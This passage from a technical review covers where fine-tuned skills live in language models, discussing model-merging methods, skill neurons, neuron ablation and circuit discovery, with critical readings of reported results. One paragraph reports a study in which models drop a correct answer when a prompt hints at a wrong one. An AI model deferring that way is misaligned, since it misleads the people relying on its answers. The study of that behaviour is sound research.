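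Changing so few weights helps the merged model keep its earlier abilities. He and colleagues tested merged CLIP models on ImageNet, and the one merged with their method best preserved CLIP's original ability.

The best region size depends on the method. It was about 1% for learned regions and 5% to 10% for regions chosen by movement. When He and colleagues cut the share of each update that TIES keeps from 20% to 5%, its language score fell from 60.0 to 51.0, yet the data-free version of their own method scored 73.4 with the same 5%. The 22-point gap is surprising because the two methods differ only at weights where changes conflict. The paper gives the scale for untuned TIES as 0.4 in one place and 1 in another. A scale of 0.4 would weaken every change and could explain much of the gap.

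Consensus masks also failed at 1%, scoring 47.7 on language and 51.8 on vision. This is expected because the consensus rule keeps only weights found in at least two masks, which for eight random masks of that size would be about 0.3% of the model's weights.

The evidence from a larger language model is weak. He et al. merged the three fine-tuned GPT2-XL models that they had also grafted individually.

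| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 27.3 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 41.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 24.7 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 36.7 |
| Localize-and-Stitch without data | 25.6 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 35.9 |
| Simple averaging | 23.4 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 34.4 |
| TIES | 23.3 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 33.0 |

The MMLU scores are again close to guessing, so they provide almost no evidence about merging. On TruthfulQA, Localize-and-Stitch had the lowest score of the seven merging methods tested. Its lead in the average therefore comes entirely from ARC.

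### The sparsity curse

Wu and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning are hard to merge, even though they often leave most stored weights unchanged and so already look like small regions. They call this the sparsity curse. They merged pairs of models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model with 7 billion weights. The table compares a pair trained by reinforcement learning with a pair trained by supervised fine-tuning, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

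| | Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | Reinforcement learning, MATH | Supervised, GSM8K | Supervised, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Mean score of the two separate models | 89.1 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 58.5 |
| Averaged weights | 82.4 | 63.0 | 94.2 | 71.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7 | 54.3 | 92.0 | 71.3 |
| TIES | 74.9 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 71.1 |
| DARE | 83.2 | 63.4 | 95.5 | 72.3 |

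All the standard methods left the merged reinforcement learning model worse than the starting model. The merged supervised models did better than both of their parents on GSM8K. On MATH, their large gain over their parents' mean score is less impressive because one parent scored only 45.5.

Wu and colleagues compared the two reinforcement learning updates layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal. They suggest that each training run finds its own shortcut to better answers, and that a model halfway between two runs has neither shortcut. As evidence, they recorded activations from one layer of 1.5-billion-weight models and reduced them to two dimensions. The merged supervised model fell within a dense band connecting its parents, while the merged reinforcement learning model fell in an unstable area between dense ones. But one of the reinforcement learning parents also lay outside a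 stable peak, and that model works, so this measure is not a reliable sign of failure.

Their proposed repair, sensitivity-aware resolving merging (SAR-Merging), treats weights differently according to which models changed them. If both models changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the model with the higher Fisher information there:

merged change = change A if Fisher A > Fisher B, and change B otherwise

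Everywhere else, the method adds the two changes. For weights that only one model changed, it then randomly drops some of the smaller half of the changes and scales up the rest, as DARE does. The experiments used a drop rate of 20%. Finally, the method scales the whole merged update.

The repaired merge of the same pair scored 86.6 on GSM8K and 70.8 on MATH, far better than the standard methods. The Fisher rule contributed most, since the MATH score was 63.5 without it. The repair prevented most of the damage on MATH, but all three 7-billion-weight merges in the study still scored below the starting model's 71.5, at 70.8, 68.5 and 68.6, so they kept none of the improvement on that test.

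It did better on 1.5-billion-weight models. Three merged math models scored 58.7 to 59.5 on MATH, above the starting model's 33.9 but usually below the better parent. Merging a math model with a coding model was harder. The coding model solved 36.6% of HumanEval's programming problems, while the averaged model solved 15.2% and the repaired merge solved 30.9%.

### Is orthogonality the cause?

Wu and colleagues cite orthogonality as a reason for failure, although it is a condition for success in the theory of task arithmetic. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* showed that supervised updates from unrelated data can also be nearly orthogonal, so orthogonality alone can't distinguish the two kinds of training.

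The math and coding pair casts doubt on the explanation. In that pair, 18.45% of the weights changed in both models, but only 1.92% changed in opposite directions. About nine in ten of the shared changes therefore had the same sign, whereas orthogonal updates would typically agree on about half. These updates were probably far from orthogonal, yet averaging them more than halved the coding score. In the 7-billion-weight pair from the table, about half of the shared changes conflicted, as expected of orthogonal updates.

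Some of the losses may also come from how the test scored answers. Before merging, the coding model scored 57.3 on the competition problems in MATH but only 4.8 on the much easier grade-school problems in GSM8K, so it probably gave its GSM8K answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognize. A merged model could lose points in the same way while keeping much of its skill.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) provides a direct counterexample. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B model on easy tasks and another on medium ones from AppWorld, a test in which a model completes errands with simulated apps. The two weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. Randomly generated updates of the same form had a similarity below 0.0001, and updates from two points in the same run had one of about 0.8, so the similarity between the two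 models' updates was small but above chance.

The merged models still did about as well as a model trained on both sets of tasks, so near-orthogonal updates from reinforcement learning do not have to ruin a merged model. Out of 168 test tasks, the jointly trained model completed 27, a merge with a method called RAM+ 26, and a TIES merge 24. The starting model completed 11. Differences of one to three tasks are within the noise, so they don't establish that the methods are equally good. On partial credit, the share of checks each attempt passed, the jointly trained model scored 0.54 and the merges about 0.45. The models also used LoRA adapters and one seed each, so full fine-tuning or other seeds might give a different result.

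### Keeping unique changes at full strength

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced RAM+, the method in McClendon's test, in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They merged three agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps, for example by calling software tools. Other groups had trained these agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning.

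| Agent | Share of weights changed | Share of those changed by no other agent | Unique weights as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 19% |
| Long documents | 54.3% | 47.5% | 26% |

Averaging three models shrinks a change that only one of them made to a third of its size, even though no other change competes with it. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test it, they added only an agent's unique changes to the starting model. These changes clearly improved performance on the agent's own kind of task and hardly affected the others, but scaling them to a third of their strength removed most of the benefit.

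For each weight, their method uses

merged change = λ × change, if one agent changed the weight

merged change = mean of the changes, if two or more agents changed it

In the plain version, RAM, λ is 1. This is the stitching rule of He and colleagues, applied to every weight that visibly changed instead of to a small learned region. RAM+ strengthens the unique changes to compensate for averaging elsewhere:

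λ = 1 + 0.1 × (shared weights / unique weights), with the ratio capped at 2

The coding agent has about 15 shared weights for each unique one, so the ratio reaches the cap and λ is 1.2.

On twelve tests of coding, tool use and long documents, RAM averaged 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6. The best standard method, DARE with task arithmetic, averaged 63.3, and the starting model 48.7. The three specialists, each used only on its own four tests, would average 64.4, so one merged model roughly matched them.

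The differences between the best methods are less certain. Scores on two of the tool-use tests rise in steps of 6.25 and 4.17 points, which implies the tests have only 16 and 24 questions, so one question can change the overall average by about half a point. Yuan and colleagues also report that 0.1 was the best of the five factors they tried on these same tests.

Wu and colleagues found that RAM failed on their math models, scoring 73.0 on GSM8K and 53.5 on MATH for the pair in the table above. They attribute its earlier success to the agents' relatively dense updates. Two of the agents did have such updates, but the coding agent changed only 3.2% of its weights, a smaller share than any model in their study. The merged model retained the coding agent's coding scores, but this doesn't prove that the coding agent's own changes still worked, because the long-document agent was about as good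 at coding.

Task choice may explain more of the merging results than sparsity does. The agents had learned different kinds of task, while most of Wu and colleagues' pairs had learned the same kind in separate runs. Merging models from two runs on the same task can only refine or disrupt a skill they share, not add a missing one. But the failed merge of math and coding models doesn't fit this explanation, and no experiment has varied task similarity and sparsity separately.

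Other recent work applies masks at different stages. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) restricts training to selected weights so that the updates are easier to add or subtract later. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) merges repeatedly instead of once, using a consensus mask in each round to keep only changes supported by enough tasks. Zhang and colleagues select directions instead of individual weights, and report merged math and coding models that outperform the best specialist in each field.

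None of these methods learns a small grafting region for each reinforcement learning model and then stitches the regions together. Trying this on Wu and colleagues' models would show whether their merges fail because of unnecessary changes that a mask could remove, or because the useful changes conflict with each other.

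## Skill neurons: single activations that predict the label

Grafting and merging are ways to look for a skill in the changes to a model's weights, but researchers can also look for it in the activations. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found a single neuron in RoBERTa-base whose activation predicts with 91.6% accuracy whether a film review is favorable, almost matching the whole model. They call such neurons skill neurons.

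The method left all of the model's weights unchanged, so the result is poor evidence of where fine-tuning stores a skill. It does provide good evidence of what the pretrained model could already distinguish.

### Prompt tuning

A prompt is normally text placed before the input, such as an instruction. Prompt tuning replaces it with trainable vectors, called soft prompt tokens, that need not match any real words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model fills a blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative". Wang and colleagues used 127 soft tokens, each a vector of 768 entries in RoBERTa-base, so they trained 97,536 numbers per task.

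Attention carries information from the review to the soft tokens, so a neuron's activation at a soft token varies with the review even though the token is always the same. This let the researchers compare activations at a fixed position across reviews of different lengths. When the researchers used activations on the review's own words instead, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

### How to compute predictivity

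For each neuron and soft token, the baseline activation is the neuron's average activation on that token over the training examples. An activation above the baseline counts as predicting one label, and any other activation counts as predicting the other.

accuracy = share of validation examples on which this prediction is right

predictivity at one token = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

The second formula also credits neurons that are less active when a review is favorable. Suppose a neuron's baseline at one soft token is 0.40 and six validation reviews produce these activations (the figures are invented).

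| Review | Activation | Prediction | True label | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Favorable | Favorable | Yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | Favorable | Favorable | Yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | Favorable | Favorable | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | Favorable | Unfavorable | No |
| 5 | 0.10 | Unfavorable | Unfavorable | Yes |
| 6 | 0.00 | Unfavorable | Unfavorable | Yes |

Five of the six predictions are right, so the accuracy and the predictivity are both 83%. A neuron with the opposite pattern would be right only once, but its predictivity would also be 83%.

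Wang and colleagues trained five prompts per task from different random starts. They took the neuron's best token in each prompt and averaged the five results:

overall predictivity = average over prompts of (highest predictivity at any token)

If the best tokens score 0.83, 0.80, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80, the overall predictivity is 0.82.

Luck can't explain a score above 90% on SST-2, the film-review task, even for the best of many candidates. RoBERTa-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which makes about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and token. The validation set had 13,470 examples, so if both labels were equally common, the best of 4.7 million random guessers would be right only about 52% of the time.

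A threshold can separate only two groups, so tasks with more labels have to be split into two-way choices. The researchers split MNLI, a sentence-pair task with three labels, into "follows" against "contradicts", and "neither" against the other two. They ranked the neurons for each split and took equal numbers from both rankings. They then trained a small classifier to choose among all three labels using the activations of the best neuron from each split. For the topic tasks AG News and DBpedia, they kept only two topics each, which is much easier than the full tasks.

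### Results on seven tasks

The table gives accuracies in percent. The two middle columns are tests of whether the neurons existed before prompt tuning.

| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Best neurons | Best neurons, random prompt | Best neurons, random network | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 89.3 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 87.6 |
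| Tweets (three sentiments) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 81.0 |
| AG News (two topics) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia (two topics) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 99.0 |

One or two neurons came close to the full model's accuracy on every task except tweets. To test whether the model relied on these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed the same number of random neurons. On tweets, disturbing the neurons that ranked highest for film reviews also reduced accuracy more than disturbing those that ranked highest for unrelated tasks.

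Tasks of the same type had similar rankings, and the rankings became more task-specific in higher layers. The choice of label words had little effect on the rankings. When the researchers trained prompts with random words as labels, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.87.

They also conclude that skill neurons don't simply detect keywords, but their word lists leave some doubt. For the best SST-2 neuron, the words that match its weights least include "sham", "bogus" and "unnatural", and the words with the lowest average activation include "repression" and "abusers". Because low activations also count toward predictivity, the neuron may respond partly to negative words.

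### Neurons that exist before fine-tuning

With random, untrained prompts, the best neurons scored 78.1 on SST-2 and above 95 on the two-topic tasks. Ordinary written prompts gave similar results. Neurons found by the same search in a randomly initialized network did far worse on these tasks, so pretraining must have produced most of the predictive ability.

This evidence is weaker for the harder tasks. On tweets, the pretrained model's neurons did no better than the random network's. On MNLI, the pretrained model's neurons scored 39.8 with a random prompt and 74.7 with a trained one, while guessing would score 33.3. Much of the trained-prompt accuracy must therefore come from prompt tuning, perhaps because it directs information to neurons that didn't previously separate the labels.

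Wang and colleagues also tested models trained with adapters and with BitFit, which trains only the biases. Disturbing the skill neurons found by prompt tuning damaged these models too. Both methods leave the feed-forward matrices unchanged, so the test doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning uses the same neurons. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) provides some evidence that many neurons keep their role when all the weights can change. It found that the token a neuron promotes most strongly was the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for 75.4% of neurons.

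For the pruned models in the table, the researchers kept 2% of the neurons in the top nine layers active, or about 550. They fixed the rest at their baseline activations, so they could replace those neurons with constants and delete their weights. This removed a third of the model's weights and made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The largest drop in performance was 6.8 points, on MNLI. However, the researchers trained new prompts for the pruned models, and these prompts may have compensated for some of the missing neurons.

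### Why predictive neurons don't locate weight changes

Panigrahi and colleagues object that activations depend on the input and on many weights, so they don't identify the parameters that hold a skill. They also note that the evidence for skill neurons came from prompt-tuned models, not fine-tuned ones.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron multiplies its only input by 2. Before fine-tuning, the earlier layers send it 0.3 for every review, so its activation is always 0.6. Fine-tuning then changes a weight in an earlier layer, and the input becomes 0.5 for favorable reviews and 0.1 for unfavorable ones. The activation is now 1.0 or 0.2, which predicts the label perfectly, but the neuron's own weight is still 2.

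In RoBERTa-base, a neuron has 768 incoming weights, 768 outgoing weights and a bias. The activation of a neuron in the tenth layer also depends on about 64 million weights in the nine layers below. Fine-tuning could make the neuron predictive by changing any of these, and prompt tuning can do so without changing any weights. To check for a link with grafting, one could count how many weights in a learned region belong to skill neurons and compare that with the count for a random region of the same composition.

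### Predicting a label and causing the output

A neuron can also predict a label without affecting the model's answer. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this with grammatical properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of a word's vector, not the neurons inside the feed-forward block.

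They ranked these entries in three ways. Two rankings came from classifiers trained to predict the property, and the third measured how much an entry's average value differed between labels, such as masculine and feminine. A classifier given only a few entries usually did best with those ranked highest by Gaussian, one of the two trained rankings. But when the researchers changed entries inside the model, those ranked highest by the third method usually had the strongest effect on the intended property, and those ranked highest by Gaussian had the weakest. This suggests that the entries that best predict a property are not always the ones the model uses.

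The method of changing the entries also mattered. For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting 50 entries toward the average for the other gender produced the same word with the wrong gender 37% of the time. Setting the same 50 entries to zero never did so and caused errors in only 1% of cases. Entries may therefore be relevant even if zeroing them has no effect, because zeroing may be an unsuitable intervention.

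Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, replicated the original skill-neuron results in RoBERTa and extended them to T5's encoder, the part of that model that reads text rather than writes it. Setting the most predictive neurons to zero again hurt both models more than zeroing random ones.

They then used adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs designed to cause mistakes. RoBERTa's accuracy on three such datasets was only 37% to 45%, yet nearly all its neurons had higher predictivity than that. This is partly because predictivity can never fall below 50%. But the best neurons also had higher plain accuracy than the model, so information about the label was present even where the model answered wrongly.

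T5's neurons had similar rankings on ordinary and adversarial data, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.84, while RoBERTa's correlations were close to zero. When RoBERTa was tested on adversarial data, zeroing the skill neurons found on ordinary data did no more harm than zeroing random neurons. A skill neuron's importance can therefore depend on the kind of input, even within one task.

### Task-specific neurons in generative models

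Later work on generative models mostly drops the soft prompts and ranks neurons in other ways. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, estimate how much the loss would change if a neuron's activation were zero:

relevance = |activation × slope of the loss with respect to the activation|

They call a feed-forward neuron task-specific if its relevance is in the top 10%. In Llama 2 7B, they switched these neurons off after fine-tuning and, in a separate experiment, trained only these neurons. The table gives average scores over six classification and six text-generation tasks.

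| Llama 2 7B | Classification | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Only a random 10% of neurons trained | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Only the task-specific 10% trained | 83.2 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuned on all tasks | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned, random 10% switched off | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuned, task-specific 10% switched off | 76.0 | 32.0 |

Switching off the task-specific neurons lowered the classification score by 11.7 points, compared with 2.9 for random neurons. The model still scored well above its starting point, so much of the skill did not depend on the task-specific neurons.

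The training result looks stronger, but the random control did suspiciously badly. A tenth of this model's feed-forward neurons contain hundreds of millions of weights, far more than the random subsets that have learned tasks well at higher learning rates. An unsuitable learning rate could therefore explain part of the gap.

Leng and Xiong also found that training more of the neurons for one group of tasks improved performance on others, and they link this to greater overlap between the tasks' neurons. But larger sets of neurons automatically overlap more and contain more trained weights, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing neurons.

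In *Let's Focus on Neuron*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) start with a trial training run, as in sparse fine-tuning. They then select whole neurons rather than individual weights, choosing those whose weights end up least similar to their pretrained values. They report that training only these neurons generally outperforms full fine-tuning.

Two methods select neurons that are unlikely to be skill neurons in the original sense. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains the neurons whose activations vary least, relative to their average, across the training data. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) proposes training "keystone" neurons, which are active in many different tasks. A neuron with nearly the same activation on every example can't predict the label, even if the model depends on it heavily.

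Simple counts of active neurons also need a baseline. *SelectInfer* (2026) takes the 40% of neurons that are most active on a set of prompts. Sets from the same task overlapped by 59% to 70%, and sets from different tasks by 24% to 26%. Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of 25%. If the paper uses that measure, sets from different tasks overlap about as much as random sets would.

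### Stricter causal tests

The usual causal test compares chosen neurons with random ones, but neurons can pass it without carrying anything specific to the question. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Yet replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12.

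This matters for Leng and Xiong's results because their relevance score can favor neurons with large, constant activations, and they switched neurons off by setting them to zero. It is less of a problem for the neurons that Wang and colleagues found, which score well only if their activations vary with the label.

Yavuz found more specific effects with two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. Copying in 12 activations from a question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Such replacements worked on 28 of 32 question-and-model pairs across three small models, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. So even neurons that carry relevant content may not be unique.

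A test on one task also can't show that neurons are specific to it. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, report that removing about 10% of the most task-specific neurons from math and coding models caused complete collapse. The models needed those neurons, but they might have needed them for everything else too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by switching off the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and comparing the damage to related and unrelated tasks.

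Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, made such comparisons for both school subjects and languages in three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. For each neuron, they calculated the share of its average activity that came from each domain. They then switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one domain, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by switching off random neurons.

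A simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in any one of the four subject areas. Switching off the neurons that favored a subject reduced performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, so these neurons were somewhat specialized but did not form a separate module.

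About 1% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code). Switching off a domain's neurons made the typical probability of the correct next token 6 to 29 times lower in that domain, with almost no average effect on the others. Unexpectedly, the models also scored 16 to 24 points lower on grade-school math problems with their code neurons switched off than with the same number of random neurons switched off.

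Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate neurons develop when the training texts use largely different tokens, as texts in different languages do. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary, so training on them changes many of the same weights. If that is right, many fine-tuned skills expressed in ordinary English should not have their own neurons, even when a classifier can easily detect the task. But the models differed in more than their training text, and no experiment directly varied how much the tokens overlapped.

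Causal results can also change with model size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing neurons associated with the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. These tests zeroed neurons after training a question-answering layer, so they measured whether the model needed the neurons to use what it had already learned. In other models, the paper zeroed the neurons' weights before fine-tuning, which tests whether they are needed to learn the task. A neuron could be needed in one test but not the other, since fine-tuning may learn to work without a neuron that the trained model would otherwise have used.

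## Weight masks compared with circuits found from activations

A skill neuron is a single component, but most answers depend on many components working in sequence. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behavior when the rest of the network is disabled. Researchers find circuits by changing activations instead of weights, so a circuit can include parts that fine-tuning did not change and leave out the weights that fine-tuning did change.

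### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one.

The basic test is activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs that need different answers, such as 7 + 12 and 7 + 15, then repeats the first run with one node's activation replaced by its activation from the second. If the answer changes, the answer depends on information that the node carries. Path patching replaces the activation along only one route through the graph, to show which later nodes use the information. Causal tracing, the method Hase and colleagues compared with editing, is another version of activation patching.

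Large models have too many edges to patch one at a time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead estimate the effect of each edge from slopes:

edge score = |change in activation · average slope of the loss|

The change is the difference between the two inputs' activations, and the average covers five points on the way from one to the other. Edge Pruning learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent, much as the grafting search does over weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, state the aim as

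minimize difference(full model's output, circuit's output), keeping at most a set share of the graph

The direction of patching also affects which heads a search finds. If two heads do the same job, disabling one has no effect because the other still works, so a search that disables parts of an intact model can miss both. A search that starts from the altered input and restores parts would find them, but it can miss heads that work only in combination. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches.

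### What the two kinds of mask select

| | Grafting | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Models needed | Pretrained and fine-tuned | One |
| Parts under the mask | Individual weights | Heads, feed-forward blocks or the edges between them |
| What replaces the other parts | Their pretrained weights | Activations from another input, or averages over many inputs |
| What the search tries to match | The correct labels | The full model's own output |
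| What the result describes | Changes from training that are enough for the skill | Components that compute the answer |

A grafted region has to supply only what fine-tuning added, whereas a circuit has to produce the answer while the rest of the graph carries no useful information about the input. It therefore makes little sense to call a region of 0.01% of the weights a more precise location than a circuit of 5% of the edges just because the percentage is smaller.

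Circuit probing combines features of both approaches. As *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, it trains a mask over a model's weights to find the smallest subnetwork that computes a proposed intermediate value.

### A toy model with one changed gain

Suppose a model judges film reviews with one attention head that pretraining has already built. At the last token, the head can attend to the review's opinion word or to a marker at the start of the text, which carries no information. The marker's attention score is always 6. The opinion word's score is 4 times a LayerNorm gain, because one channel of the vector marks opinion words. The share of attention on the opinion word is then

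share = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 4 × gain))

The head outputs this share for a favorable word and minus this share for an unfavorable one. The model gives a verdict only if the output is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

Fine-tuning changes only the gain, raising it from 1 to 2. The share rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so the model begins to give verdicts. The table shows four experiments on a review that contains the word "superb".

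| Experiment | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Graft the gain into the pretrained model | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Graft all the head's own weights into the pretrained model | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| In the fine-tuned model, use the head's output for a "dreadful" review | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Copy the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A weight mask would contain the gain and none of the head's weights, while a circuit would contain the head, since changing the head's output reverses the verdict. That test can't detect the gain because the gain is the same for both reviews. Patching the pretrained model would also identify the head, though the head's effect there is much weaker.

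Copying the head's activation restores the skill even though fine-tuning didn't change the head's weights, because the activation already includes the effect of the gain.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. It studied how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt includes a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three instruction-tuned models, giving eight attention heads the activations they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

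They then reset the query and output weights of the important heads to their pretrained values in a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model had followed the wrong hint on 80% of the test prompts before the reset, and it followed it on 81% to 82% afterward. However, copying the early layers of the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one made the pretrained model follow hints more often. The heads take part in the behavior, but changes to these weights don't explain why fine-tuning altered it. The experiment doesn't show which early-layer weights are responsible, so the cause need not be a gain.

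### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning builds a new circuit or improves an existing one. In their task, the model reads a description of what is in seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and then has to complete "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it, two of which had been trained on arithmetic and became better at tracking the boxes' contents as a side effect.

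Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads compute the position of the right object in the text, others pass the position to the last token, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object's name. They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the activations of all the other heads with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
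|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit keeps 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score about zero. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models still use the old circuit, but weaker evidence about where their improvement comes from. The two arithmetic models gained 16 points over Llama-7B, and they keep only 6 or 7 of those points when limited to the old circuit's 72 heads. Their own circuits, found by the same method, have 175 heads and include most of the original 72. The extra heads do the same kinds of work as the old ones. The feed-forward blocks also stayed active, so any improvement in them counts toward the circuit's score.

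To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B as the models processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. As in the toy model, this shows where the improvement appears, but not which weights produced it. Grafting those heads' weights into Llama-7B would show whether the heads had changed.

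### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning often adds only a small "wrapper" around an ability the model already has. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew what the models had learned.

Jain and colleagues pretrained a model mainly to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model, it could count *a*s again and became worse at the new task. Those neurons were therefore necessary for the new behavior, and fine-tuning had not erased the model's ability to count *a*s.

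They chose the neurons by how much removing them helped with the old task, so the search could have rebuilt some of that ability. But a simple classifier could predict the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations, which supports their interpretation.

The wrapper was clearest when the training data allowed a shortcut and the learning rate was small. In a related experiment on transformers whose weights encoded a hand-written program, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut changed the attention pattern itself.

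Jain and colleagues also trained models on short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. In one of these models, fine-tuning had reduced the share of stories with twists to 12%, and 30 steps of retraining raised it to 56%. A model pretrained on stories without twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. The fine-tuned model relearned faster because fine-tuning had suppressed much of its ability to write twists without deleting it.

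### Circuits for skills the model lacked

Wang and colleagues object that earlier circuit studies used tasks the pretrained models could already do, so fine-tuning could add little. They chose five kinds of math problem on which Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%.

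They fine-tuned the model with LoRA and extracted a circuit containing 5% of the edges at each of several points in training. On the three tasks they highlight, the edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. But a node leaves a circuit only when it loses all its edges, so edges would tend to change faster than nodes even if the changes were random. A comparison with randomly rewired circuits would show how much of the difference this effect explains.

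Wang and colleagues also used the circuits to improve LoRA. They found the five layers whose edges had changed most between the pretrained and fine-tuned circuits, then trained a new model with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. The table compares this with raising the rank in five random layers, which trains the same number of parameters.

| Task | Layers chosen by circuit | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
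| Addition and subtraction | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The choice of layers clearly helped on two of the tasks. But the method needs a fine-tuned model to choose the layers, so it can't be used to pick layers before any fine-tuning.

### Channels with large activation differences

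In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compared locations found from activations with locations found from weights. They used two 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models, a general assistant and a math specialist. Their unit is the channel, one output of a weight matrix, which depends on one row of that matrix.

They ranked the channels in two ways. The activation ranking uses the average difference between the two models' activations on the same text. The weight ranking uses the length of the difference between the two models' rows:

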